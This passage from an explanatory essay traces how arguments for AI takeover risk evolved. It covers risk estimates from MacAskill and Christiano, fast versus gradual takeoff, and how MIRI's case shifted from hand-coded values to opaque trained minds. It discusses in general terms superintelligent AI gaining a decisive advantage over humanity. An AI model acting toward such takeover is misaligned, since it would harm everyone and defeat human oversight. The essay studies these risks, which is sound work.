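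That is still an enormous risk, and the critics' own estimates are substantial too. MacAskill called a takeover risk between 1% and 40% "high, but not extremely high", and elsewhere gave a range of 1% to 10%. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at about 10%, but counted only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and fail. The 46% later listed for him covers much more, so the value of about 40% for g calculated from it may overstate how much of his worry came from AI takeover. He thought the work was worth doing even at 10%. If solving the problem could cut the risk to 5%, and one more researcher could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, the researcher would lower the risk to humanity by 1 in 20,000.

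A gradual takeoff with a g of 10% and one with a g of 90% call for different policies. Measures that add a few months of practice may be the most valuable thing anyone can do if practice removes most of the risk, but they are hardly worth having if it removes little. MacAskill wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a bit, including some to slow an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

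### Never essential, or rebuilt?

MIRI insisted in 2025 that its argument works without a fast takeoff. The 2008 argument may still have depended on one, since the conclusion could have stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

Collier believed that parts of the argument for catastrophe had changed. She wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and argued that its values would shift suddenly as it improved itself into a superintelligence. In the 2025 book, the danger instead comes from the way developers now train AIs, which produces minds nobody designed or understands. Harms remembered the older argument differently. In Harms's account, nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to write a process that would arrive at them, and the danger that values might drift during self-improvement was only one part of the problem. Alignment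 therefore looked too hard from the start, however fast AI progressed.

Harms did report a change in the kind of failure Yudkowsky expected, though not in the outcome. Yudkowsky had recently explained that the book puts little emphasis on an old argument about how easily a future could go wrong if an AI had nearly all of the right values but missed one. He thought present methods were so crude that nobody was likely to come that close.

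*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. The early writers described what would happen if someone switched on a self-improving, better-than-human AI in a world with no others like it. Christiano could accept that such an AI would improve explosively, but he expected somewhat weaker AIs to have already changed the world in the years before. On this view, the original argument was never refuted, but it was narrower than people thought, and those who came to expect gradual progress had to work out the rest for themselves.

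Shlegeris's recollections suggest that the argument was rebuilt. When he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he understood them to be arguing that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one, because weaker AIs would have had little effect. He made that argument himself until about 2020, when he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He acknowledged that he may have misunderstood them. But in 2021 Yudkowsky predicted to Christiano that economic growth would remain ordinary until AI suddenly killed everyone, which is very nearly the argument Shlegeris remembered.

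In *The Problem*, MIRI still expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage very quickly after that. It cites a Go program that went from no knowledge of the game to far surpassing every human player in three days. But MIRI now says its conclusion would not change much if its expectation of speed were wrong.

Yudkowsky's 2013 remark about gradually larger disasters is the best available evidence of whether he would have denied then that the argument for catastrophe survives gradual progress. It implies that he expected warnings to help a good deal but doubted they would come. By 2025, developers were seeing what Harms called a steady trickle of red flags. These were nothing like the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind, but Harms complained that developers saw them and carried on.
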